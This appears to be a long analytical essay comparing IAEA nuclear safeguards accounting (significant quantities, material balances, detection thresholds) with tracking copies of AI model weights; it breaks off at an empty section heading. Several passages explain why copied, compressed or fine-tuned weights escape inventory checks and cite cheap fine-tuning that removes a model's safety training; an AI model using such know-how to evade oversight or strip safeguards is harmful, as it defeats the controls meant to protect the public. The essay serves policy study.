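# Nuclear Material Accounting and Safeguards Concepts Applied to Copies of AI Model Weights

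## Nuclear safeguards and model weights: the two things being compared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Since 1957 it has promoted the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checked that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Developers store them as files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Since 2023, company heads, politicians and researchers have suggested that the world may need an "IAEA for AI", and in some versions its inspectors would monitor the weights of the most capable models. The IAEA developed its methods for metals, powders and spent fuel. Unlike these materials, weights can be copied perfectly, so someone can take a copy and leave the original in place.

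### Declaring and verifying

Most safeguards agreements follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state declares what material it has and where, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check.

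The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines safeguards as the technical means by which the agency verifies that states are keeping their commitments. The definition includes nothing about stopping violations, and locks, fences and guards are the responsibility of the state and the plant operator. If inspectors find plutonium missing, they report it, and governments decide what to do. Safeguards may still deter a government that is considering cheating, because cheating is less attractive if it is likely to be discovered before the government has a bomb. Nobody can say precisely how strong this deterrent is, and the agency itself calls it "essentially non-quantifiable".

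Inspectors look for diversion, which under the standard agreement means the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities, either for weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because unknown purposes count, missing material is enough, and inspectors do not have to find a weapons workshop or prove intent.

For its first decades, the IAEA looked mainly at what states had declared. In the early 1990s it learned that some states, Iraq above all, had been running undeclared programmes at undeclared sites, and it began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses these two tests as the starting point for its framework. Most of the difficulty in applying them to model weights comes from checking completeness.

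Correctness is largely a matter of bookkeeping. A plant operator divides the site into material balance areas, which are bounded places where the operator can determine how much nuclear material is in every transfer across the boundary and, when a stocktaking requires it, how much is inside. The operator keeps the books, periodically measures what is there and reports the results. The agency examines the records and takes its own measurements. Any gap between the books and the stocktaking, called material unaccounted for, needs explaining. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Where a process step involves commercial secrets, a state can ask for a special balance area around that step, which lets inspectors account for what goes in and what comes out. AI developers would presumably ask for the same arrangement.

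How inspectors check a balance area depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor, are items, meaning identifiable units. As long as nobody takes them apart, an inspector can count them, check their identities and confirm with an instrument that they contain what they should. Most reactors and fuel stores handle material in this form. Powders, liquids and gases are bulk material, and so are fuel pellets when there are too many to label individually. The operator has to measure bulk material, and every measurement has some error. Some of the material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where the operator can usually only estimate it from a model of the equipment. Enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants (which extract plutonium from spent fuel) all handle material in bulk, which makes it hard to account for.

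These safeguards depend on the physical properties of nuclear material. The material is nearly conserved, so a kilogram of plutonium that arrives in one place has left another. Reactors create plutonium and isotopes decay (plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years), but physicists can calculate these changes and accountants record them as gains and losses. The material is also scarce. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that weapons and most reactors depend on. Producing either in weapon-usable form is hard because it requires an enrichment plant for uranium, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant for plutonium. Inspectors can also detect the material by its radiation and by stray particles that cling to surfaces. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that routine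 inspections can pick up the tiniest traces and so expose secret work.

### A trained model as a file

A neural network turns an input into an output by a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are for the most part the numbers it multiplies by, and training consists of adjusting them until the outputs are good. The size of the resulting file is simple arithmetic:

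size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The same model can be stored in files of quite different sizes. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per parameter, a common format. It takes up 1 TB at one byte and 500 gigabytes at half a byte, with some loss of precision at half a byte. Developers of the leading closed models mostly do not publish parameter counts, but terabytes seems to be the right order of magnitude, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses it for large models.

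A computer copies such a file by reading its bytes from one storage device and writing the same bytes to another. The original does not change, and the copy is exactly as good. An engineer can confirm that the two files match by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's whole content, so identical files have the same hash, and changing even a single bit produces a different one.

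Copies accumulate through ordinary work. The training cluster saves snapshots at intervals so that a hardware failure does not lose weeks of computing. The finished weights are copied to inference servers, the machines that run the model for users, and loaded into the memory of their chips. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1 TB model needs at least thirteen of them for one working copy, and a popular service runs many such groups in parallel. Developers also keep backups, copies for internal research, and copies in the data centres of cloud companies that rent them computing or sell access to their models. A developer would probably need some time to count all the copies of its best model.

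*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a stricter practice in which the developer keeps the weights in only a few physical locations, such as the data centre that trained the model, because outsiders can monitor a model's use only if they can monitor every place that runs it. The proposal depends on security that another party can verify, and security good enough to keep out the most capable states could take many years to build.

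A weight file resembles an item in the agency's terms because it is discrete. Unlike a fuel assembly, it can be checked without any measurement error, because its hash identifies its content. But the hash can't serve as the identifier for a particular copy. The agency's accounting rules don't allow two batches of material in one balance area to have the same identifier at the same time, and copies of a weight file have the same hash by definition. An inspector can use the hash to determine which model a file contains, but not which copy it is or how many others there are. A register of copies would have to identify them by device and location.

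The four physical facts fare as follows.

| Property | Nuclear material | Weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved | Material that leaves a store is missing from the store | A copy leaves the original complete and in place |
| Scarce | Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces; 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235 | Anyone with access and enough storage can make more copies |
| Hard to make | Requires enrichment, or a reactor and reprocessing | Training requires very large data centres; copying requires a disk or a network connection |
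| Detectable | Emits radiation and leaves particles behind | Emits nothing; on a disk it is data among other data, and after encryption it looks like random bytes |

As the third row shows, training a leading model is an industrial undertaking comparable to enriching uranium, but all the effort goes into the first copy. A second bomb's worth of plutonium still has to be produced in a reactor. Much of the dispute about an "IAEA for AI" depends on whether people are thinking about training a model or copying it.

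### The call for an "IAEA for AI"

The comparison entered general debate in May 2023. Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate. On 22 May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. This agency would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the Pope, the UN Secretary-General and others made similar calls that year, but that nobody had a substantive proposal at the time.

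Very little of this concerned model weights. The OpenAI post mentions levels of security, but it suggests tracking computing power and energy use, which are both physical and large. People used "IAEA" to mean an institution with inspectors, and hardly anyone asked what the inspectors would count.

Critics responded within weeks. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stewart (2023) first raised a political objection. States built up nuclear safeguards because they agreed about the danger, but in June 2023 Stewart saw neither an established path by which AI could destroy the world nor the consensus needed for collective action. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart also objected that AI is intangible and therefore hard to safeguard in the way nuclear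 material is. That same month, Afina and Lewis went further, judging that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI. They reasoned that a nuclear weapon requires particular materials in particular forms, so controlling those materials physically prevents others from building one, whereas AI is general-purpose software and open-source versions of it were already spreading.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn extended the argument from materials in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They use the term excludability for the extent to which someone can restrict access to a resource. They describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which needs something that its members control and nobody else can get, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but Nvidia chips have reportedly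 been smuggled to China on a large scale, and Horowitz and Kahn expect the few firms that now dominate chip production to lose their lead in time. Trained models are even harder to restrict, since they are software that companies have commercial reasons to spread. They also argue that AI is useful for nearly everything and that its strategic value grows gradually, whereas a first nuclear weapon transforms a state's position at once. These two points bear more on whether states would want such a regime than on whether inspectors could run one.

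Another objection is that inspectors cannot measure an AI system's capabilities the way they measure nuclear material. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, scores six governance arrangements on six dimensions and rates the IAEA "strong" on accountability because its inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopic ratios and detect traces of fissile material. They can do this without being as capable as the people they inspect. Tests of an AI model can show that it has some ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. This is a serious problem for certifying models as safe, but less of one for counting copies. An inspector who doesn't know what a model can do can still compare two hashes, although the comparison only shows what is on the disk being inspected.

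*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws structural lessons from the IAEA, but still gives copying as one limit of the analogy, since anyone who gains access to weights can copy and distribute them without the physical constraints that govern fissile material. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart of the agency was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

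In the best-known reply, Belfield accepts that a trained model may be intangible but writes that this is "certainly not true of the process" that produces one, and so proposes inspecting training instead. If the trends of 2024 continue, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-class chips, which would be hard to hide. Many steps in the AI supply chain also have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if algorithms improve enough or if developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the International Atomic Energy Agency as a role model for overseeing computing power, mainly because it layers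 inspections, cameras, environmental samples, satellite images and material accounts.

This seems right as a defence of monitoring training, but it is a concession that such monitoring can't track copies. An agency that knew of every large training run would know which weights were created and when, but would have no way of telling where they went afterwards.

The difference between tracking chips and tracking weights is easy to miss because the two tasks tend to appear together. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage favours the idea of such an agency and thinks the chip supply is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Brundage's inspectors would visit data centres to check that no GPUs, the chips that do the computing, are going missing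 and that nobody is sneaking out model weights on thumb drives. An inspector with a list can discover a missing GPU a month later from its empty slot, but copying weights onto a thumb drive removes nothing from the data centre, so a stocktaking at that point will find nothing wrong.

### Twenty-four tools, and a list of hardware

Nearly all of this argument was about whole institutions. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the agency's 24 tools one by one, without taking a side on whether an "IAEA for AI" is a good idea. The tools are grouped by the kind of information the agency uses to evaluate a state: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as open sources. Krawec looks for counterparts to each tool in model development and in computing hardware, then judges the feasibility of each counterpart by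 four questions: how technically complex it would be, whether it requires several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to implement it, and whether it could start within about a year.

Krawec discusses three of the tools at length. The agency's open-source database rates high, the voluntary reporting scheme rates medium, and the physical inventory listing rates low. Twice a day, the database gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts for analysts to review. It rates high because independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Under the voluntary reporting scheme, states tell the agency more than they have to. AI companies already publish system cards, which are documents on a new model's abilities and risks, but any extension depends on the companies' goodwill.

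These ratings measure how easily somebody could start using a tool, not how much it would reveal. A database of public reports, for example, would rarely show where a secret file is. The tool with the lowest rating is the closest to nuclear material accounting. In nuclear practice, a physical inventory listing is a complete, itemised list of the material in a facility or balance area, with its type, quantity, location and form and any changes since the last report. Krawec's counterpart is a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a developer or data centre operator would list chips, processors, server boards, memory, data storage units, networking equipment and cooling systems, and submit the list in confidence to a central authority. The rating is low because no authority has the power to demand such a report, though Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound.

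Storage units appear on that list, but the files on them do not. A translation of the nuclear form understandably lists hardware, because hardware is the part of an AI system that behaves like nuclear material. A chip is in one place at a time, factories make a finite number of them, and removing one leaves a gap in the inventory. A more literal translation would list the weights themselves: which model and version, on which devices, in what numerical format, and whether encrypted. Inspectors with access to the devices could confirm every line of such a register by comparing hashes. This would show that the register is correct, but to show that it is complete they would also need a way to detect copies that are not on it. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here that hashing does not make up for, because undeclared plutonium has to come from a store that is now short or a reactor that ran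 in a way its operator did not declare. An undeclared copy of a model can be made from any copy on the register without changing it, so the registered copy will still pass inspection.

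## Significant quantity: how much of a model is enough

Inspectors cannot investigate every missing gram of plutonium, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a measure of how much matters, called the significant quantity. The IAEA defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Accounting for model weights requires a similar measure, which means deciding what unit to use and which models are worth counting.

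### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The agency currently uses these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | Direct use |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | Direct use |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Direct use |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | Indirect use |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | Indirect use |

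Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. This includes plutonium in spent fuel, even though a state first has to extract it from the highly radioactive fuel. Indirect-use material needs enrichment or time in a reactor first. Enrichment leaves some uranium-235 in the waste stream, so a state that starts with natural uranium needs more uranium-235 than ends up in the weapon.

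The values also allow for manufacturing losses, such as the plutonium wasted in converting a compound to metal and machining the metal into parts. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so the 8 kg value leaves some margin. The agency warns against confusing its values with critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction.

The significant quantity determines how much inspection a plant gets. Under the agency's criteria, inspectors do enough work to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during an accounting period. The operator still has to explain a smaller discrepancy, but the agency does not plan its inspections around it. If a state takes 0.8 kg ten times in one period, the thefts add up to a significant quantity. The harm grows with larger amounts, since 16 kg is enough for two weapons and 80 kg for ten.

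Cochran and Paine (1995) called the values for direct-use material technically indefensible in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They wanted an eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. By their estimate, the Nagasaki design would still have produced a one-kiloton explosion with 3 kg of plutonium, and the United States had tested devices of about that yield with 1 to 2 kg in 1951. They also pointed out that a state can take material from several plants, so the threshold at each plant should be well below the amount needed for a weapon.

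One of their examples shows how the threshold affects when the agency must act. A plant handles 700 kg of plutonium a year, and each year about 15 kg of it sticks in the equipment, where the operator can measure it only to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, and the agency, whose threshold is 8 kg, begins to worry. If the threshold were 1 kg, the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out in the first year.

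The agency hardly disputed the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the Wall Street Journal that it had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but that its member states set them. Kyd thought that accounting for smaller losses could easily double the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections. The formal reply, which Cochran and Paine reprint, came from B. Pellaud, the head of the safeguards department, who cited repeated reviews that had considered mass, isotopes, the spread of weapons technology and cost, and had found too little reason for a change. Pellaud added that safeguards also work below 8 kg, because inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount.

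Outside experts disagreed about whether to lower the plutonium value. The physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing government adviser, wanted it lowered to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed any cut because it wasn't clear that terrorists could do what expert designers can.

The plutonium value was still 8 kg in the agency's 2022 glossary. In *Significant Quantities Rant*, Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012) find Cochran and Paine's criticism convincing but defend the number because governments have agreed on it and people can use it as a reference point without knowing how good a particular state's designers are. This defence is reasonable for plutonium because an error in the threshold has limited consequences. If the true figure is 1 kg, the agency may overlook enough material for several weapons, which is much less serious than overlooking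 enough for several hundred.

### One copy

Model weights do not behave this way. A 1-terabyte model needs at least thirteen H100 chips to run, so a thief with 13,000 of these chips has enough for 1,000 instances (copies of the model running side by side). If the thief steals one copy of the weights, ten rounds of doubling produce 1,024 copies, enough to run all 1,000 instances. Starting with two stolen copies would reduce this to nine rounds.

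As a rough formula:

weapons = plutonium stolen ÷ 8 kg

instances = chips available ÷ chips per instance, provided the thief has at least one copy

| Units stolen | Weapons, if a unit is 8 kg of plutonium | Instances, if a unit is one copy and the thief has 13,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the thief buys another 13,000 chips, the values in the last column double in every row except the first, but stealing more copies doesn't change them. The significant quantity for a complete model is therefore one copy, and what the thief can do with that copy depends on hardware.

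A second copy has a little value to a group that already holds one, because it is a backup if the first is seized and may be a newer version. If a different group steals it, the danger increases because there is now a second holder with its own chips and aims. But the first group could have given the second a copy at any time and kept its own, so the number of thefts is a poor indicator of the number of holders.

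A thief with only twelve chips, too few to run the model, has still acquired something, because the thief can keep the file and rent or buy more chips later. The IAEA's inspection criteria are based on a similarly cautious premise, that a state may already have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever is known about that state. Anyone accounting for weights would likewise have to assume that the chips needed to run the model exist somewhere.

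With a threshold of one copy, there is no tolerable loss. Governments could argue about 1, 4 or 8 kg because each figure bought a different amount of safety at a different price. For weights there is nothing to bargain over between zero and one. It also changes what a good detection rate is worth. Suppose that each attempted theft has a 1% chance of success and that thieves make 100 independent attempts. On average, one succeeds. If each attempt is for 8 kg of plutonium, the average loss is one weapon's worth. If every attempt is for the same model, the chance that it gets out is

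1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and whoever gets it first can supply everyone else. A safeguards system that stops 99 thefts in 100 would be impressive for plutonium and probably inadequate for a model.

### What counts as a copy

Most thieves could use part of the file the developer stores, or a smaller or altered version of it, instead of an exact copy. An accounting rule has to cover these versions too.

Uranium accountants have a related problem, because a kilogram of uranium can be nearly useless or nearly a bomb. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues complain about people who ignore this. In 2012 The Economist reported an Israeli official's view that Iran's 100 kg of 20% enriched uranium would be enough for up to four weapons if Iran enriched it further. In fact it contained 20 kg of uranium-235, less than one significant quantity. The agency has a unit that adjusts for quality, the effective kilogram.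 For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

so 100 kg at 20% comes to 4 effective kilograms, and 100 kg at 90% comes to 81. It would be convenient to have an "effective copy" that discounts incomplete or degraded weights in the same way, but the discount is hard to justify for most of the cases that matter.

A neural network passes its input through many layers, each working on the output of the one before. The first half of the file alone gives no usable answers, so it is worth much less than half as much as the whole file. The last few layers add proportionally less value, because a thief who lacks them may be able to train replacements. How many layers can be replaced this way depends on the model and on the thief's data and chips. A sensible rule would treat any large fraction of the file as a whole copy.

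The rule would also have to add up stolen fractions of a model. All copies of a model are identical, so a thief can take the first half from one data centre and the second half from another and combine them. Cochran and Paine make a similar point about nuclear material diverted from several plants. Nuclear accountants look for small thefts that add up to a significant quantity within one accounting period. For weights, the running total should cover every site and continue for as long as the model is worth stealing, because pieces taken months apart can still be combined.

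Compressing a model by storing its parameters at lower precision can shrink the file to a quarter of its size, which also makes it quicker to steal. The compressed copy is slightly less accurate, and its hash is unrelated to the original's. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed open-weight models on consumer hardware. A compressed copy that scores a few points lower on a test may be just as good for the thief's purpose, so it should count as one full copy.

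**Fine-tuned derivatives.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, to change its behaviour or give it a speciality. It costs very little compared with the original training. Gomes cites 2024 experiments in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A derivative like this has nearly all of its parent's abilities but a different hash. If the register of copies treated it as a new model, a developer could take every copy off the register by making trivial changes to each one. The register should therefore list derivatives under their parent, which requires a way to recognise them.

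The one exception is an adapter, a small separate file in which engineers often store only the changes to the parent model's weights. An adapter does nothing without those weights, so it makes no sense to count it as a copy.

### A model made from another's answers

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to classify. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a model without copying its weights, by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers.

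In 2026 this theoretical worry became an open dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. By September, it had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

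The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. According to the advisory, they took billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It also links particular models, saying for example that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2. Not all of the details are accurate. The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

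*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but its complaint is about false accounts and breached terms of use. Tian's point about the technique does not answer that complaint.

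To an accountant, all this traffic looks like sales. A billion tokens of English text take up roughly 4 gigabytes, far less than a terabyte of weights, and they leave through the channel the developer built for customers. The accountant can count the exchanges, but the count does not show how much ability the new model gained from them. That depends on which questions the competitor asked, how good its own model already was and what other training it did. Nobody could therefore defend a significant quantity for these exchanges comparable to the 8 kg set for plutonium.

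Distillation resembles undeclared production of nuclear material more than it resembles theft. A state can misuse a declared reactor by placing undeclared uranium in it as a target. The reactor's neutrons turn some of the target into plutonium, while all the declared fuel remains in place. So besides looking for diversion, IAEA inspectors must do enough work at a plant to conclude that nobody produced or separated undeclared direct-use material there. In distillation, the stronger model corresponds to the reactor, but the party misusing it is usually a customer rather than the operator.

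If so, a distilled model is a new model and not a copy. Whether it belongs on a register should depend on what it can do, regardless of how it was made. This makes the register more consistent, but also heavily dependent on the rule for deciding which models to register.

### Which models to count

Nobody needs to account for every model. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and most of them are harmless. Governments have so far tended to set the threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

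The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk, though the developer can rebut the presumption. European Commission guidelines treat 10²³ operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The US Commerce Department set a threshold of 10²⁶ for classification 4E091, an export control category that it created in January 2025 and withdrew that May. The US threshold is the closest of the three to nuclear accounting because it applied to the weights themselves.

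A common approximation for the total is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model that uses all of its one trillion parameters for every token on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European threshold and slightly below the American one. To reach 10²⁵ operations, a developer needs roughly 10,000 H100s for a month. A compute threshold is practical for inspectors because they can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they run, even before training ends and without seeing the model.

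A fixed compute threshold goes out of date for two reasons. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so models that would once have exceeded the threshold fall below it. Meanwhile, chips become cheaper and more plentiful, so more developers exceed it with models that no longer stand out. An agency that never adjusted its threshold would register more and more models and still miss some of the ones it cared about.

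The figure also misses later changes to a model. Gomes observes that under the Commission's guidelines only a significant modification creates new duties for whoever makes it, yet removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computation. Distillation is also a problem, because the new model benefits from operations that somebody else performed. NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company obtained from other firms' models. A count of DeepSeek's own training operations would likewise leave out the computation behind that data.

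The alternative is to set the threshold by tested capability, for example whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or break into a well-defended network unaided. This is closer to what people fear. It also treats compressed, fine-tuned and distilled models fairly, because each is judged by what it can do.

A threshold based on tested abilities has practical drawbacks. A developer can only test a model that exists, and by then the training cluster has saved many snapshots of it. The results depend on the tools and instructions that testers provide, so a model that falls below the threshold in March may exceed it in June with better tools and the same weights. Every important derivative needs a new test. The threshold also changes over time, because better defences can make a once-dangerous ability fairly harmless, and once an open-weight model has the ability,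 guarding closed models no longer keeps it from anyone.

Plutonium has none of these problems. The agency traces its 8 kg figure to a 1967 United Nations document, and even the harshest critics wanted to change it only by a factor of eight. They thought that advances in knowledge of weapon design had made the figure outdated, but the metal itself has not changed. The European and American compute thresholds were set within a year of each other, yet they differ by a factor of ten.

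The two kinds of threshold would probably work best at different stages. A compute threshold can determine which models go on the register at first, while they are still in training and can't be tested properly. Capability tests can then determine which models stay on it, and whether to add distilled or unusually efficient models that the compute threshold missed. The register would also need a rule for removing models. The IAEA can end safeguards on material that has been consumed, or diluted until it is unusable for any relevant nuclear activity. Model weights can't be diluted, but a developer could reasonably stop accounting for a model once anyone can download equally capable weights.

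## Material unaccounted for: why the books still balance after a copy is taken

Once accountants have settled on a unit, they can check whether any units are missing. In nuclear safeguards, they use an equation that compares the stock in a plant's records with the stock its staff find. Applied to model weights, the equation gives the same result whether or not somebody has stolen the model. Weights still seem to suit it better than plutonium does in one respect, because people can count copies instead of weighing them.

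### The material balance

The IAEA calculates material unaccounted for (MUF) with this equation:

MUF = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, so it should have 510 kg left. If the staff find only 507 kg, MUF is 3 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative one is an apparent gain.

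A store of intact fuel assemblies should have a MUF of exactly zero, because its staff only have to count them. Any other result means somebody made a mistake or moved an assembly, and inspectors have to find out which. Operators of plants that handle material in bulk can't expect zero, because of measurement errors, residues in the equipment and plutonium that leaves with the waste. Theft would add to the same total, so accountants need to know how large a MUF the harmless causes can produce.

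The agency publishes the uncertainty it expects for each type of plant, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. The figures are standard deviations, which measure the typical size of the combined error. They range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for waste stores, with 0.5% for plutonium fuel factories and 1% for plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel.

At a large plant, a 1% uncertainty is a lot of plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to process 800 tons of spent fuel a year, and about 1% of that fuel is plutonium. In *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009), Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant, puts the plutonium at about 8,000 kg a year and the uncertainty at 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman quote these figures in *Can the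 IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014), a critical review of the agency's record.

The 8,000 kg is a round number. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) cites the Japanese power companies' estimate of 6.6 tons, which would make the uncertainty 66 kg. The plant has also not yet started regular operation. Its builders had postponed completion 27 times by May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The operator plans to produce the first plutonium in the second half of fiscal year 2027, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' summary, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026).

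### What a yearly balance can detect

An inspector can't conclude much from a MUF of 80 kg at such a plant, because measurement error alone would push the result at least that far above or below zero in about one year out of three. The agency therefore has to choose an alarm level, above which it treats a loss as probably real.

If the errors follow a bell curve, an alarm level of 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg, produces a false alarm in 5% of honest years. A real loss of 132 kg would then set off the alarm only half the time, because the errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level:

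detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This would be enough for about 33 weapons at 8 kg each.

| Plutonium actually taken in the year | Chance that the yearly balance raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

So when a state takes one significant quantity, the chance of an alarm rises by about one percentage point. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the same formula and reports that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a detectable loss of 246 kg for Rokkasho. For a time, the IAEA used such figures as its working goal because it had accepted that accounting could not detect a loss of 8 kg at large plants. It has apparently since abandoned that goal, and Lyman suggests that doing so could be seen as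 a way of hiding how poorly the method performs.

The agency can detect smaller losses if it accepts more false alarms. Lyman favours this, arguing that people have accepted much more sensitive airport screening since the attacks of September 2001 and that plutonium deserves at least as much caution. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or even switch the system off. Contrary to Lyman's preference, the IAEA's glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false alarm rate. At that rate, the detectable loss in the example above rises to about 318 kg.

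A state that understands these numbers can take a modest amount of material without falsifying its records and let the shortage pass for measurement error. The agency calls this diversion into MUF.

Inspectors can detect smaller losses by closing the books more often. In one week the plant in the example would handle about 154 kg of plutonium. One per cent of that is 1.5 kg, so the smallest detectable loss would be about 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. Miller showed that weekly balances could in principle reveal the abrupt removal of 8 kg.

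Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment. So operators who want weekly figures have to estimate what is inside the pipes and tanks while the plant runs. This is called near-real-time accountancy. The estimates have their own errors, which don't shrink just because the period is shorter. One system at Rokkasho, which measures fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium, has an uncertainty of 6%.

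Slow theft is still hard to catch. A thief who takes 8 kg over a year removes about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly uncertainty. Adding up the weeks helps only if the errors are random, because random errors partly cancel and the uncertainty for the whole year falls to about 11 kg. If a scale always reads 1% too high, the errors accumulate and the uncertainty is back at 80 kg. Real plants have both kinds of error.

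### Sixty-nine kilograms at Tokai

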